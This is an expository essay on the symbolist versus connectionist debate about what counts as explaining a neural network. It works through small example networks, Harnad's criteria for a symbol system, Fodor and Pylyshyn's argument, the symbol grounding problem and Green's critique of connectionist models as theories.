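# Symbolists and connectionists on what counts as an explanation of a neural network

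## Neural networks, symbol systems and what it means to interpret a part

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and run today's chatbots. They learned these abilities from examples during training, without a programmer writing down the steps. Two schools of thought disagree about what would explain such a network. Symbolists, also called classicists, explain thinking as rule-governed operations on symbols. They consider a process explained when each of its parts and steps has a meaning and the meanings fit together. Connectionists explain thinking by networks of simple units whose connections are learned. Many think that general principles, or patterns over many units, can explain a network in which no single unit stands for anything.

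Both schools began with the human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, symbolists compared higher thought to a digital computer producing strings of symbols by following a program. Their best-known defenders against connectionism were the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who published a long critique of it in 1988. The connectionists included a group around the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) opens with the question "What makes people smarter than machines?" The two camps were not entirely separate, since some connectionists thought the brain's network carries out a symbolic program and saw their own job as finding out how.

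### Units, weights and learning

A unit outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming number x by the weight w of the connection that carries it, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias, b), and puts the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function may be a sharp step or a smooth S-shaped curve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates the idea with a unit that computes "and". The unit has two inputs that can be 0 or 1, two weights of 1, a bias of −1.5, and a step function that returns 1 for any total above zero. When both inputs are 1, the total is 0.5 and the unit outputs 1. When only one input is 1, the total is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. With a bias of −0.5, the unit computes "or" instead.

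Designers usually arrange units in layers. Input units receive the problem, output units give the answer, and the units in between are hidden units. Setting three numbers by hand is easy; setting thousands is not, and the method that made it unnecessary for networks with hidden layers became famous through Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Training starts from small random weights. The network receives an input, and the procedure compares each output y with the desired output d. The total error over all outputs and examples is

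E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

The procedure works backwards from the output layer, calculating how the error E would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E, and repeats the whole process many times.

The training examples specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not what the hidden units should do. The learning procedure determines when a hidden unit should be active, which, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". The designer chooses the number of units, the examples and the learning rule, but has no direct control over what the hidden units come to do.

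One of their networks is small enough that we can see this happen. It has six input units in a row, each on or off, two hidden units, and an output unit that should come on only when the row is symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the weights into one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Mirrored positions have equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical row adds up to zero, and a negative bias keeps the hidden unit off. The sizes are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows a different sum, so only its mirror image can cancel it. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any lopsided row switches on one of the two, and that unit suppresses the output. Each hidden unit can fairly be described as detecting lopsidedness in one direction, although nobody designed either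 unit to do so.

### Symbolic programs and semantic interpretation

Whoever writes a symbolic program can already say what its parts mean. For example, a programmer who writes a rule that takes any sentence of the form "p and q" and returns "p" knows what the letters, the rule and the result are for. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* describes a weather program that stores a number at one address in the computer's memory. The machine only reads and overwrites the number, but the people who built the program interpret it as the air pressure at a certain spot on the Earth's surface.

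That assignment is a semantic interpretation: it gives a meaning to a state or part of a system. Naming one part is cheap, though, and interpreting a whole system is much harder. A puzzle that the same course takes from the philosopher John Haugeland brings out the difference. A game has fourteen tokens, the letters a to n. Each move starts from a string of letters and adds more letters at the end. Now let the letters stand for the ten digits and the four signs of arithmetic. There are over 87 billion ways to do it, and here is how two of them turn out, reading each expression strictly from left to right:

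| Starting string | Letters added | First labelling | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| aka | ce | 7 + 7 = 14 | 0 + 0 = 24 |
| bkfnb | b | 3 + 6 / 3 = 3 | 1 + 5 / 1 = 1 |
| cgmami | egj | 12 × 7 × 5 = 420 | 26 × 0 × 8 = 469 |

Both labellings give every letter a meaning and turn the starting strings into proper expressions, but the moves are true only under the first. These three moves do not settle the whole code, since d, h and l never occur in them, but further moves would rule out more alternatives. The first labelling is also a systematic interpretation, meaning that it covers the whole system and that the meanings of wholes follow from those of their parts. For example, "cg" means twelve because c means one, g means two, and c stands in the tens place. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made systematic interpretability a requirement in his definition of a symbol system.

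The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, stated the condition for an adding machine. Let g be the function from the buttons someone presses to what the display then shows, and let I be a mapping from buttons and displays to numbers. The machine adds if some single mapping satisfies

g(x) = y if and only if plus(I(x)) = I(y)

for all its inputs. The printing on the buttons does not matter. If a factory put the wrong labels on them, a patient user could still work out which button means five by finding the mapping under which the sums come out right. Good intentions do not matter either. A programmer may say that a data structure represents the opponent's hand at bridge, but if the program does not work, Cummins argued, the structure was only meant to represent it.

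This test is demanding, but more than one interpretation can pass it. The "and" unit also fits "or" in every case if we read 0 as true and 1 as false throughout, because its output is 0 whenever at least one input is 0.

### Localist and distributed representation

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each its own unit, as localist networks do. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for something, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, argue for the distributed method while granting that the localist one is easier to understand and build.

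A single network can contain both localist and distributed representations. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to activate the unit for the right relative. The input layer is localist, with one unit that stands only for Colin. That layer feeds six hidden units that represent all 24 people, so Colin is represented there by a pattern across the six. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, the network got the other four right. Each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, so what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

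Hinton and colleagues explained this kind of carry-over with apes and onions. In a version with invented numbers, the pattern for chimpanzees over four units is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the pattern for gorillas is 1, 1, 1, 0. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, training adds 0.2 to the weight from each active unit to a "likes onions" unit. The chimpanzee pattern now sends that unit an extra 0.6. The gorilla pattern, which shares two of the active units, sends it an extra 0.4, though the network has learned nothing about gorillas. In a localist network, the change would affect only the chimpanzee unit, and the network would need another mechanism to extend it to gorillas.

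It is tempting to equate "distributed" with "unreadable", but the family-tree network shows that this is too quick. One of its six hidden units mainly separates the English from the Italians, another encodes a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. A person is a pattern, and some elements of the pattern still have a plain meaning of their own. Other networks are less obliging. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, had no unit for vowels and none for consonants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it had two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units. (Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, called the activities of single units in such patterns subsymbols.)

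Symbolists and connectionists do not divide neatly over local and distributed representations. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* points out that classical models also describe concepts as bundles of features, with one feature serving many concepts. And some connectionists prefer localist networks, as Page (2000) did in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*. Hinton and colleagues warned that someone who builds a localist network by hand knows what every part stands for and may feel they understand the network, but that this feeling can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends mainly on how all the parts interact.

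### What counts as explaining

Philosophers have offered several accounts of explanation, and symbolists and connectionists rely on different ones, often without saying so. The symmetry network can serve as the test case. Why does it keep its output off when shown a row with only the first unit on?

One account explains an output by its causes. For example, the first input unit sent a large positive number to a hidden unit, which came on and suppressed the output. We can check this claim by setting that one weight to zero, and the same row then leaves both hidden units off and the output on. Deciding which causes to mention is difficult, because in a large network thousands of weights contribute to every output, and so do the transistors underneath. The philosopher Stephen Yablo suggested that a good cause is proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough detail to produce the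 effect and no more. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle, the cause is that the triangle is red, not that it is scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too.

On a second account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from at least one general law and the particular conditions. Here the general statement would be that, with these weights, the hidden units' inputs cancel only for symmetrical rows. This row is not symmetrical, so the output must be off. The deduction needs no claim about what any unit stands for, which is partly why it appeals to people who want to explain networks by general principles. A well-known weakness of this account is that one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, even though the shadow does not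 explain the height.

The third account, developed by Sylvain Bromberger and Bas van Fraassen, treats an explanation as an answer to a question, so whether it is a good one depends on what the asker wants to know. The cancelling weights explain why this row fails when another passes, but someone who asks why the weights cancel needs to hear about the training. Two explanations that look like rivals may therefore answer different questions. The risk is that any satisfying answer will be accepted, and people are sometimes satisfied by falsehoods, so an answer must also be true of the network.

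Questions can also differ in level. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels in his book *Vision* (1982): what a system computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and what hardware it runs on. A cash register, for example, adds up prices, works digit by digit with carrying, and is built from metal wheels or transistors. Knowing the answer at one level leaves much open at the others. Haugeland used "level" in another sense in *Semantic engines* (1981). One machine can imitate a second, which imitates a third, so that a single physical object is all of them at once, and Marr's three questions apply to each.

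Much of the argument about explanation depends on where units and weights belong in Marr's scheme. Symbolists tend to treat them as hardware that implements some algorithm. Many connectionists place them at the level of the algorithm, because they think the spread of activation is the process itself and does not implement a further program.

### A theory of the mind, or an object to explain

The literature often conflates the question of whether a network is a good theory of the human mind with the question of whether anyone can explain the network. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. Rumelhart and colleagues said that their learning procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains, yet they explained the symmetry network thoroughly. A network could equally match human behaviour closely, including its mistakes, without anyone understanding how it worked.

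*Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a commentary on Page's article, argues that distributed representations contribute little to psychology because they are normally closed to theoretical interpretation. This conclusion needs a further premise, that a model helps psychology only if psychologists can say what its parts mean. A symbolist may well accept that premise, but a connectionist who thinks the principles of learning provide the explanation will not.

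Today's AI systems make the second question urgent, whatever the answer to the first. A doctor or an engineer who relies on a language model has reason to ask how it reaches its answers, even if it resembles no human mind. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) notes that the designer of a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, does not specify what information its parts will pick out from the surrounding words. Training determines that, as it did for the two hidden units of 1986. Researchers have found short, intelligible descriptions for some of the resulting mechanisms, but Russin and colleagues considered it an open question whether all of them have such descriptions.

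## The symbolist standard: every part and every step must have a meaning

A short description of one mechanism inside a language model would not satisfy a symbolist. The description also has to fit with descriptions of all the other parts, so that the whole passage from question to answer reads as a chain of meaningful steps. The demand is clearest in a definition. Drawing on Turing, Fodor, Pylyshyn and others, Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), listed eight properties that together make something a symbol system:

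1. It has a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of the tokens, not to their meanings.
5. Applying the rules means combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are atomic, with no smaller tokens inside them.
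7. Others are composite strings.
8. The entire system and all its parts are semantically interpretable.

Sums worked out on paper from written instructions have all eight. Harnad applied the last one to single tokens, strings, rules, and every manipulation the system could perform, including those it does perform. On this view, a chunk of a system cannot be symbolic by itself, even if it is easy to interpret.

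That is why Harnad, following Fodor and Pylyshyn, did not count networks as symbol systems. Their internal states can be interpreted in isolation, but so can the states of anything. For example, the labels "nationality" and "generation" fit two hidden units of the family-tree network, but the network has no operation that joins "English" and "second generation" into a longer expression that could itself become part of another. In Haugeland's letter game, by contrast, "c" and "g" make "cg", and "cg" can go into a sum. Networks therefore fail the seventh and eighth criteria.

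Not all symbolists accept the whole list. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a symbolic machine may have all its rules wired in. Some rules have to be, since a machine that needed to consult a rule before applying any rule could never start. But they argued that the structures the rules transform must be explicit. For example, a program that parses English must write out the structure of each sentence, but it doesn't need to contain a written grammar.

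### The condition on each step

Cummins's test for an adding machine looked only at the buttons and the display. Symbolists extend the test to everything in between. Let T(s) be the state that follows state s, let I assign a proposition to each state, and let D be a rule of reasoning that derives one proposition from another. The standard is then

I(T(s)) = D(I(s)) for every state s that the system can enter

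There are two ways to get from a state to a new proposition. We can let the machine take its step and then read the result, or we can read the state first and apply the rule ourselves. The standard requires both routes to end at the same proposition, every time. (Category theory offers a more general way to write this.)

A further condition concerns parts and wholes. Fodor and Pylyshyn stated it with a mapping F that runs the other way, from expressions to physical states:

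F[P & Q] = B(F[P], F[Q])

Here B is some physical relation between the two states, not necessarily closeness in space. We apply the formula twice for the expression (A & B) & C, and the same relation that joins A to B also joins A & B to C. Without this condition, a machine could have a separate, unrelated state for each expression, and nothing physical would correspond to the fact that A is part of A & B.

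### Adding 3 and 5

Binary addition illustrates the standard. To add 3 (011) and 5 (101), we start at the right. In the ones column, 1 + 1 makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the twos column, 1 + 0 plus the carried 1 makes 10, so we again write 0 and carry 1. The fours column, 0 + 1 plus the carried 1, also makes 10. The last carry becomes the leading digit of the answer, 1000, which is 8.

| Columns added so far | Digits written | Carry | What the state means |
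|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| ones | 0 | 1, standing for 2 | 1 + 1 = 0 + 2 |
| ones and twos | 00 | 1, standing for 4 | 3 + 1 = 0 + 4 |
| ones, twos and fours | 000 | 1, standing for 8 | 3 + 5 = 0 + 8 |

The carry is the same mark in each row, but it stands for 2, then 4, then 8, depending on its place. The third row, for example, covers the last two digits of each number, 11 and 01, which stand for 3 and 1.

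Each row also follows from the one above. If a and b are the digits in a column, c is the carry coming in, s is the digit written and c′ is the carry going out, then

a + b + c = s + 2c′

To get from the second row to the third, we add the twos digit of 011, which is worth 2, to both sides of 1 + 1 = 0 + 2. That gives 3 + 1 = 0 + 2 + 2, and the rule combines the two 2s into one carry worth 4. We can stop the machine after any column and find a true statement about part of the sum.

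A device could instead store the answers to all 64 sums of two three-digit binary numbers and look up the one it needs. It would also return 1000 for 3 and 5, so it would pass Cummins's test, but it would have no intermediate state that means 2 or 4. Fodor and Pylyshyn counted storing every pair of inputs and outputs as an inappropriate trick. A symbolist can say what the table contains, but the device does no reasoning that could be explained.

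### Two networks that give the same sums

The look-up table is an easy case because it has almost no internal structure. In a 1985 technical report, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described two networks that are a harder case. Both add two numbers from 0 to 3, each written as two binary digits, and get all sixteen sums right.

The smaller network's two hidden units are the carries. The first comes on when both ones digits are 1. The second comes on when at least two of these three are on: the two twos digits and the first carry. The output unit for the twos column receives +1 from each of those three and −2 from the second carry. If one of the three is on, the total is 1 and the output unit comes on. If two are on, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and it stays off. If all three are on, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and it comes on. This is the equation for a column, rearranged as s = a + b + c − 2c′. Even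 the weight of −2 has a meaning, because each carry takes two out of the column it leaves.

The other network learned its weights over 3,020 presentations of each sum. Each of its three hidden units can be described simply. One comes on when the total is below two, and another when neither ones digit is 1. In Rumelhart and colleagues' list of all sixteen sums, the third is on exactly when the total is below four, which makes it the second carry with on and off reversed, though they called its conditions "more complex".

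But the network does not do column addition, because its hidden units leave out the first carry. The three units are off, on and off both for 1 + 1, which has a carry out of the ones column, and for 1 + 2, which does not, so no reading of them, singly or together, can recover that carry. The network still gets the right sums because it also has direct connections from the inputs to the outputs.

Rumelhart and colleagues were content to observe that "the network is balanced so that this works", and wrote that in most such networks the pattern over the hidden units matters, not the meaning of any one unit. A symbolist would call the three descriptions true but isolated. To explain the network by the symbolist standard, someone would have to find a different method of addition, perhaps one that compares totals with two and four, and show that every step of the network is a step of that method.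 The network's answers alone cannot show whether such a method exists. With two hidden units, training sometimes produced essentially the carry network, which is the readable version, but it often got stuck in a state that gave 4 as the answer to 3 + 3.

### Why labelling the nodes is not enough

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that labelling a network, however well, cannot make it meet the standard. They compared two tiny machines that infer A from A & B. One is a network in which a node labelled "A & B" excites a node labelled "A". (By "node" they meant either a single unit or a group of units, because the argument is the same for both.) The other has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P & Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P.

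If we relabel the network's nodes "tea" and "Tuesday", it will behave exactly as before, because the labels are on our diagram and are "not part of the causal structure of the machine". A designer may use labels to decide which nodes to connect, but they have no effect once the machine is running. In the tape machine, however, replacing "A & B" on the tape with "C & D" changes the output to "C". Even replacing it with "B & A", which is logically equivalent, changes the output to "B".

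Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about structure. The tape machine's mark "A & B" contains the mark "A", and what the machine does depends on that part. The node labelled "A & B" has no part that means A, although its label does. A defender of networks may find this comparison uneven, because the tape machine also responds to marks rather than to our labels, and a node's activation is as good a cause as any mark. This is correct, but it does not answer the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that nodes represent things or that their activations have effects.

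Spreading the representation over several units does not remove the problem. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three units labelled "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". The units labelled "Mary-object" and "Mary-subject" need have nothing in common except a word in their labels. The scheme also fails when the network has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". We could add units for narrower roles, such as being the one who hates Sally, but Fodor and Pylyshyn calculated that we would then need roughly as many units as there are sentences in the language.

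The symbolists accepted that a network could run a symbolic machine, as any computer hardware can. In that case the symbols explain the reasoning, and the network explains how the symbols are built. They argued separately that human thought must use symbols, because people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom accepted the point about labels but drew a different conclusion. His *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) defines a symbol as any indivisible element that is distinct from the others, whether or not it stands for anything. Under this definition, a network's hidden units are symbols with a number attached. They stand for no object and designate only the process of adding up inputs and transforming the total. This makes networks a kind of symbol system, but only by giving up Harnad's eighth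 criterion. If a hidden unit's only meaning is "add up the inputs", every hidden unit in every such network means the same thing, so we cannot use that meaning to explain how one network adds numbers and another reads aloud.

### One event, both a cause and a step of reasoning

This strict standard gives symbolists an answer to an old problem about the mind. Someone who believes that John went to the store and Mary went to the store concludes that Mary went. We can explain this with a reason (the conclusion follows from the belief) and with a cause (some neurons fired and made others fire). But it is hard to see how the content of the belief could cause anything physical, or what difference it could make if the neurons' firing is enough to produce the conclusion.

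Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer combines two ideas. The first is that, in a suitable language, the form of a sentence is a guide to what follows from it. For instance, any sentence of the form "S1 and S2" both contains S2 and entails it. The second is that it is possible to build machines that respond to form. A machine that responds only to the shapes of its symbols can therefore derive true sentences from other true sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the same view of reasoning, in which mental representations have both a syntax and a meaning, and the processes that operate on them are sensitive only to the syntax.

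The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, worked this out for a simple adder by distinguishing a function on symbols, which takes the numerals "1" and "1" to the numeral "10", from a function on numbers, which takes one and one to two. The two functions match in every case, which explains how a device that only manipulates symbols manages to add. In the sum of 3 and 5, the second carry coming on is an electrical event with an electrical cause. The same event is also the step from "1 + 1 = 2" to "3 + 1 = 4", so the meaning does not have to be a second event or an additional cause.

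A critic could want a fuller explanation. The account explains why the machine's causal steps match the reasons for them. But the machine's parts do not respond to meaning, so on this account only the shapes of the symbols cause those steps.

Block's adder also shows the lowest level at which parts must have a meaning. One of its gates outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. This gives the correct right-hand digit because, in binary, 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 both end in 0. It would fail in decimal, where 1 + 1 ends in 2. So the adder's inputs and outputs refer to numbers, but the gate's refer to numerals. How the gate works is a question for electronics, and Block illustrated how little the answer matters by drawing a gate made of a cat and three mice.

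The standard therefore applies only down to the smallest parts whose job we can describe in terms of symbols. A symbolist can excuse a network whose single units mean nothing by saying that the units lie below that level, like the wires in a logic gate. But then there must be larger parts that do have meanings, and the symbolist must say what they are.

### Whose interpretation is it?

Harnad, who had stated the standard so strictly, also made the best-known objection to it. He compared a symbol system to a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone would find that each entry leads only to more strings of characters. A reader who already knows Chinese can interpret the whole book systematically, but to the learner it never comes to mean anything. Harnad argued that the meanings in a symbol system are likewise "parasitic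 on the meanings in our heads". He called this the symbol grounding problem, and took it to be the lesson of John Searle's thought experiment in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, answers letters written in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters.

The usual symbolist reply, which Harnad attributed to Fodor, is that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this left nearly everything unexplained, because picking out the things symbols refer to is most of what a mind does. Another reply, which Rosenbloom takes from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, is that the critics have misread the theory. In the classical definition, an expression designates a thing only if how the expression is used depends on what the thing is like, so grounding was part of the idea from the beginning. That is a fair reading of the definition,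 but it does not show how any system meets the requirement.

Block described two attempts to explain how symbols get their meaning. On the first, a symbol means whatever it reliably varies with, as the number of rings in a trunk varies with the age of the tree. This is plausible for "yellow" but much less so for "magnetic field", since people can stand in a magnetic field without believing they are in one. On the second, a symbol gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. For example, a person means "and" by a symbol because they find it compelling to infer "grass grows" from "grass is green and grass grows".

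Numerals are a problem for the second account. Suppose every numeral stands for twice its usual number. Our sum becomes 6 + 10 = 16, the carries stand for 4, 8 and 16, and every step is still valid. The adder meets the formal standard under both readings, and would also meet it if we tripled or quadrupled the numbers. Block answers by including perception and action in a symbol's role. For example, we say "two cats" when we see two cats, but not when we see four. This works for us, but an adder has no perception to settle what its numerals stand for.

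How much this matters depends on what we want to explain. An engineer who wants to know why an adding machine gives the right answer can use the interpretation without caring whether the carry means four to the machine. The objection is much more serious for a theory of the mind, since our thoughts are about things whether or not anybody interprets us. Harnad proposed grounding the basic symbols in sensory input. A learned detector would pick out the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything else, and the name "horse" would attach to the detector's output. Harnad suggested that connectionist networks could do the learning, but pointed out that the detectors are not symbolic. If the proposal is right, a mind must contain parts that fail the symbolist standard, and its symbols have meaning only because of those parts.

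### Thermostats and walls

Another worry is that the standard is too easy to meet. We can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees and turn it off above 70", and we could find rules in almost anything in the same way. Harnad replied that behaving in accordance with a rule is different from following one. The rule is not written anywhere in the thermostat, and it has no parts that the device could recombine into other rules.

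Fodor and Pylyshyn cannot rely on the first half of this reply, because they allow rules to be wired in, and a wired adder, like a thermostat, contains no written rule. For them the difference has to be in the states. Unlike the thermostat, the adder writes strings of digits whose parts have their own meanings, and its next step depends on those parts.

Searle went further and argued that even a wall is a computer. If we call one aspect of the wall "0" and another "1", then call some aspect of it a moment later "1", the wall has computed 0 + 1 = 1. Block replied that a real adder must also be one that would have given the right output if its inputs had been different. Harnad's eighth criterion captures this requirement because it covers possible manipulations as well as actual ones. A machine that computes 3 + 5 would, if given 3 + 4 instead, have carried nothing and written 111. Nobody has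 any reason to think that the wall meets this requirement. Block granted that we have a good deal of freedom in how we interpret a device, but that freedom has limits.

Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, tried to distinguish trivial symbol systems from nontrivial ones. If a system has just two symbols, one meaning "life is like a bagel" and the other "life is not like a bagel", we can swap the meanings and nothing goes wrong, so we learn very little from the interpretation. But if we swap the meanings of "true" and "false" in English, or of "if" and "not", the language as a whole stops making sense unless we adjust the meaning of everything else. Harnad suspected that the difference between trivial and nontrivial systems is all-or-none, but did not define it formally.

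The doubled numerals suggest that the extent to which a device's operations fix the meanings of its symbols may be a matter of degree. If a device only adds, every numeral could stand for twice its usual value and the sums would still be true. If the same device also multiplies, "3 × 5 = 15" would have to mean that 6 times 10 is 30, which is false, so the doubled reading works only if we also change what "×" means. The more operations share the same symbols, the fewer ways there are to interpret them all consistently.

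## The demand that each unit stand for something in the theory

A symbolist wants to know what a unit means. Psychologists who offer a network as a theory of the mind face the more basic question of what the unit corresponds to in the mind. The psychologist Christopher Green (1998) pressed this question in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, which drew over a dozen commentaries and replies in the electronic journal *Psycoloquy*. Green's argument does not assume that thought is symbolic, which he treated as a separate issue. It rests on what scientists expect of any theory.

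The two questions are easy to confuse because both are phrased with the word "represent". Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, separated two senses of it. A circle in a diagram of an atom represents an electron, but the electron represents nothing. Green called the circle's relation to the electron t-representation, with "t" for "theoretical". In a theory of the mind, a term may t-represent somebody's belief that it is raining, and that belief in turn represents the rain. Green called this second relation s-representation, with "s" for "semantic". The symbolist standard concerns s-representation, but Green demanded only t-representation, so a unit that corresponded to a neuron would meet the demand even if the neuron had no meaning.

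### Genes, memory stores and unit 123

Theories often postulate things that nobody has observed. Mendel never saw a gene, but he used genes to predict how often a trait would appear in the next generation. Suppose a pea plant has two copies of a gene for flower colour, and purple (A) masks white (a). If we cross two Aa plants, the offspring are AA, Aa, aA and aa in equal proportions, so a quarter of them are white. The white gene has no visible effect in either parent, but without it the theory could not predict the white offspring. Green argued that every gene in the theory had a specific role of this kind.

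The same was true of the memory model that Atkinson and Shiffrin published in 1971. It has a short-term store, which holds a few items for as long as we rehearse them, and a long-term store, which holds a practically unlimited number without rehearsal. Psychologists could not observe either store directly. They designed many experiments to block one store so they could study the other.

Symbolic computer models have many more theoretical entities, but each still has a function. Berwick's 1985 model of grammar included a rule called ATTACH-NOUN because, without it, nouns would not attach to noun phrases and the output would be ungrammatical. By contrast, Green thought the right answer to why a connectionist network needs unit 123 was probably "No reason in particular", since the network would do about as well without it.

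Green had built such a network, LOGINET2, which rewrote formulas of logic, for example turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q". After training on 80% of the standard transformations, it got the other 20% right. In the Logic Theorist, an early symbolic program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, we can point to the part that rewrites "if p then q". In LOGINET2, the same hidden units and weights carry out every transformation, and Green held that nobody could describe their activity in logical terms. Other researchers, however, have interpreted the hidden units of some trained networks.

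To show why this matters, Green imagined a historian who trains a network to predict revolutions. The inputs describe the economy, the morale of the population and the political ideas of the day. The outputs are possible outcomes, such as a revolution, superficial concessions or an uprising that the government crushes. Between them are 72 hidden units, which the historian calls a distributed representation of the situation. The network predicts very well, but this gives the historian no reason to think that revolutions involve 72 of anything. If the hidden units had stood for leaders or parties, the historian might have had a theory. Since they don't, Green concluded, the historian has learned very little about revolutions.

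### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind these examples goes as follows:

1. Each unit and connection in a network is a theoretical entity, as a gene or a memory store is.
2. In a distributed network, most of these entities are optional. A model with 326 units would probably have worked as well with 325 or 350.
3. A model's success supports only those entities that it needed in order to succeed.
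4. The success of a distributed network therefore supports hardly any of its units. At most, it supports the claim that some network of this general kind is involved.
5. Even this support is weak, because a network with hundreds of adjustable weights may fit the data through sheer flexibility.

We can make step 3 precise with Bayes' rule. Let U be the claim that something in the mind corresponds to unit 123, and let D be the data that the model fits. Then

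P(U | D) / P(not U | D) = [P(D | U) / P(D | not U)] × [P(U) / P(not U)]

If the data are equally probable with and without the unit, the first fraction on the right is 1. We should then believe in U exactly as much as we did before we built the model.

Step 2 is not true of every network. If we deleted one of the two hidden units in the symmetry network, the network would accept every row that is lopsided in one direction. Green granted that removing units must eventually do harm, but noted that researchers usually include many more than the minimum because networks with spare units learn faster and generalise better. That is a good engineering reason to include them, but it isn't evidence about the mind.

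Step 1 is more controversial. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, followed the psychologist Mark Seidenberg in rejecting it outright, arguing that connectionist theories consist of principles, not units. A reviewer for *Psycoloquy* objected more modestly that the theoretical entity may be the unit as a general type. Physicists explain the behaviour of a gas by large numbers of molecules without having to justify each molecule individually. Green replied that we have plenty of independent evidence for molecules but none for units, which modellers postulate only to make their networks behave as desired.

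I think this reply gives up part of the original demand. If independent evidence for molecules in general is enough, a theory can be good even though its individual molecules have no separate jobs. Connectionists would then need evidence for units in general. Green also considered the defence that a young theory deserves time to find such evidence, as early atomic theory did, and admitted having no conclusive argument against it. But Green thought the two cases differed, because nobody has said where to look for units, whereas we would see atoms if we could look closely enough at any object.

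Some connectionists would be content with the conclusion in step 4, that a certain general kind of network is involved. Green thought this too vague to be worth much. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Green argued that a theory is scientifically important to the extent that a test could refute it. Green also argued that modellers who don't count the details of their networks as part of their theory protect those details from refutation.

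As for step 5, suppose the historian's network has ten inputs and five outputs, with connections only between neighbouring layers. Its 72 hidden units then have 72 × (10 + 5) = 1,080 weights to adjust. There have been far fewer revolutions than that, so the network could simply memorise them. LOGINET2 also got new cases right, so it must have done more than memorise its examples. It must have found some pattern in the logic problems, but people may solve them using a different one.

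None of this applies to a network that someone studies in its own right. Unit 123 of a chatbot exists, so no one needs to justify postulating it, though we can still ask what it does.

### Networks as laboratory animals

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. A programmer needs a theory before simulating one. Someone who trains a network to read aloud may still learn nothing about how reading works.

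McCloskey suggested treating networks like animal models. Researchers experiment on rats when experiments on people would be impractical or unethical, and then generalise the results. A network has further advantages, because we may do anything we like to it and we know its exact structure, which we can never know for a human brain.

Green raised two objections. The first is that we have reasons to expect rats to resemble us, since we share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, but no such reasons to expect a network to. The second is that running a network is a long calculation, not an experiment. Its result could not logically have been different, and looking at the output is like looking at a mathematician's answer.

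The objection about calculation proves less than Green wanted. A weather forecast is also the result of a calculation, and we learn something from it because nobody could have done that calculation in their head. We can learn what a set of assumptions implies by running a network, but not whether those assumptions are true of people. On that second question, the objection about rats is a serious one. Researchers who want to generalise from a network to people have to show that the two are alike, for example by checking whether damage to the network produces the same errors as damage to the brain.

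### Giving every unit a job in advance

Others accepted Green's demand and claimed that some networks already meet it. Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, pointed out that Green's complaint applies only to networks with distributed hidden units. In a localist network, every unit has an unambiguous interpretation. One example is the interactive activation model of 1981, which McClelland and Rumelhart built to explain how people recognise letters and words. Its unit for "work" receives activation from the units for the word's letters and suppresses the units for rival words such as "word". This unit is as easy to justify as ATTACH-NOUN, because the model could not recognise "work" without it.

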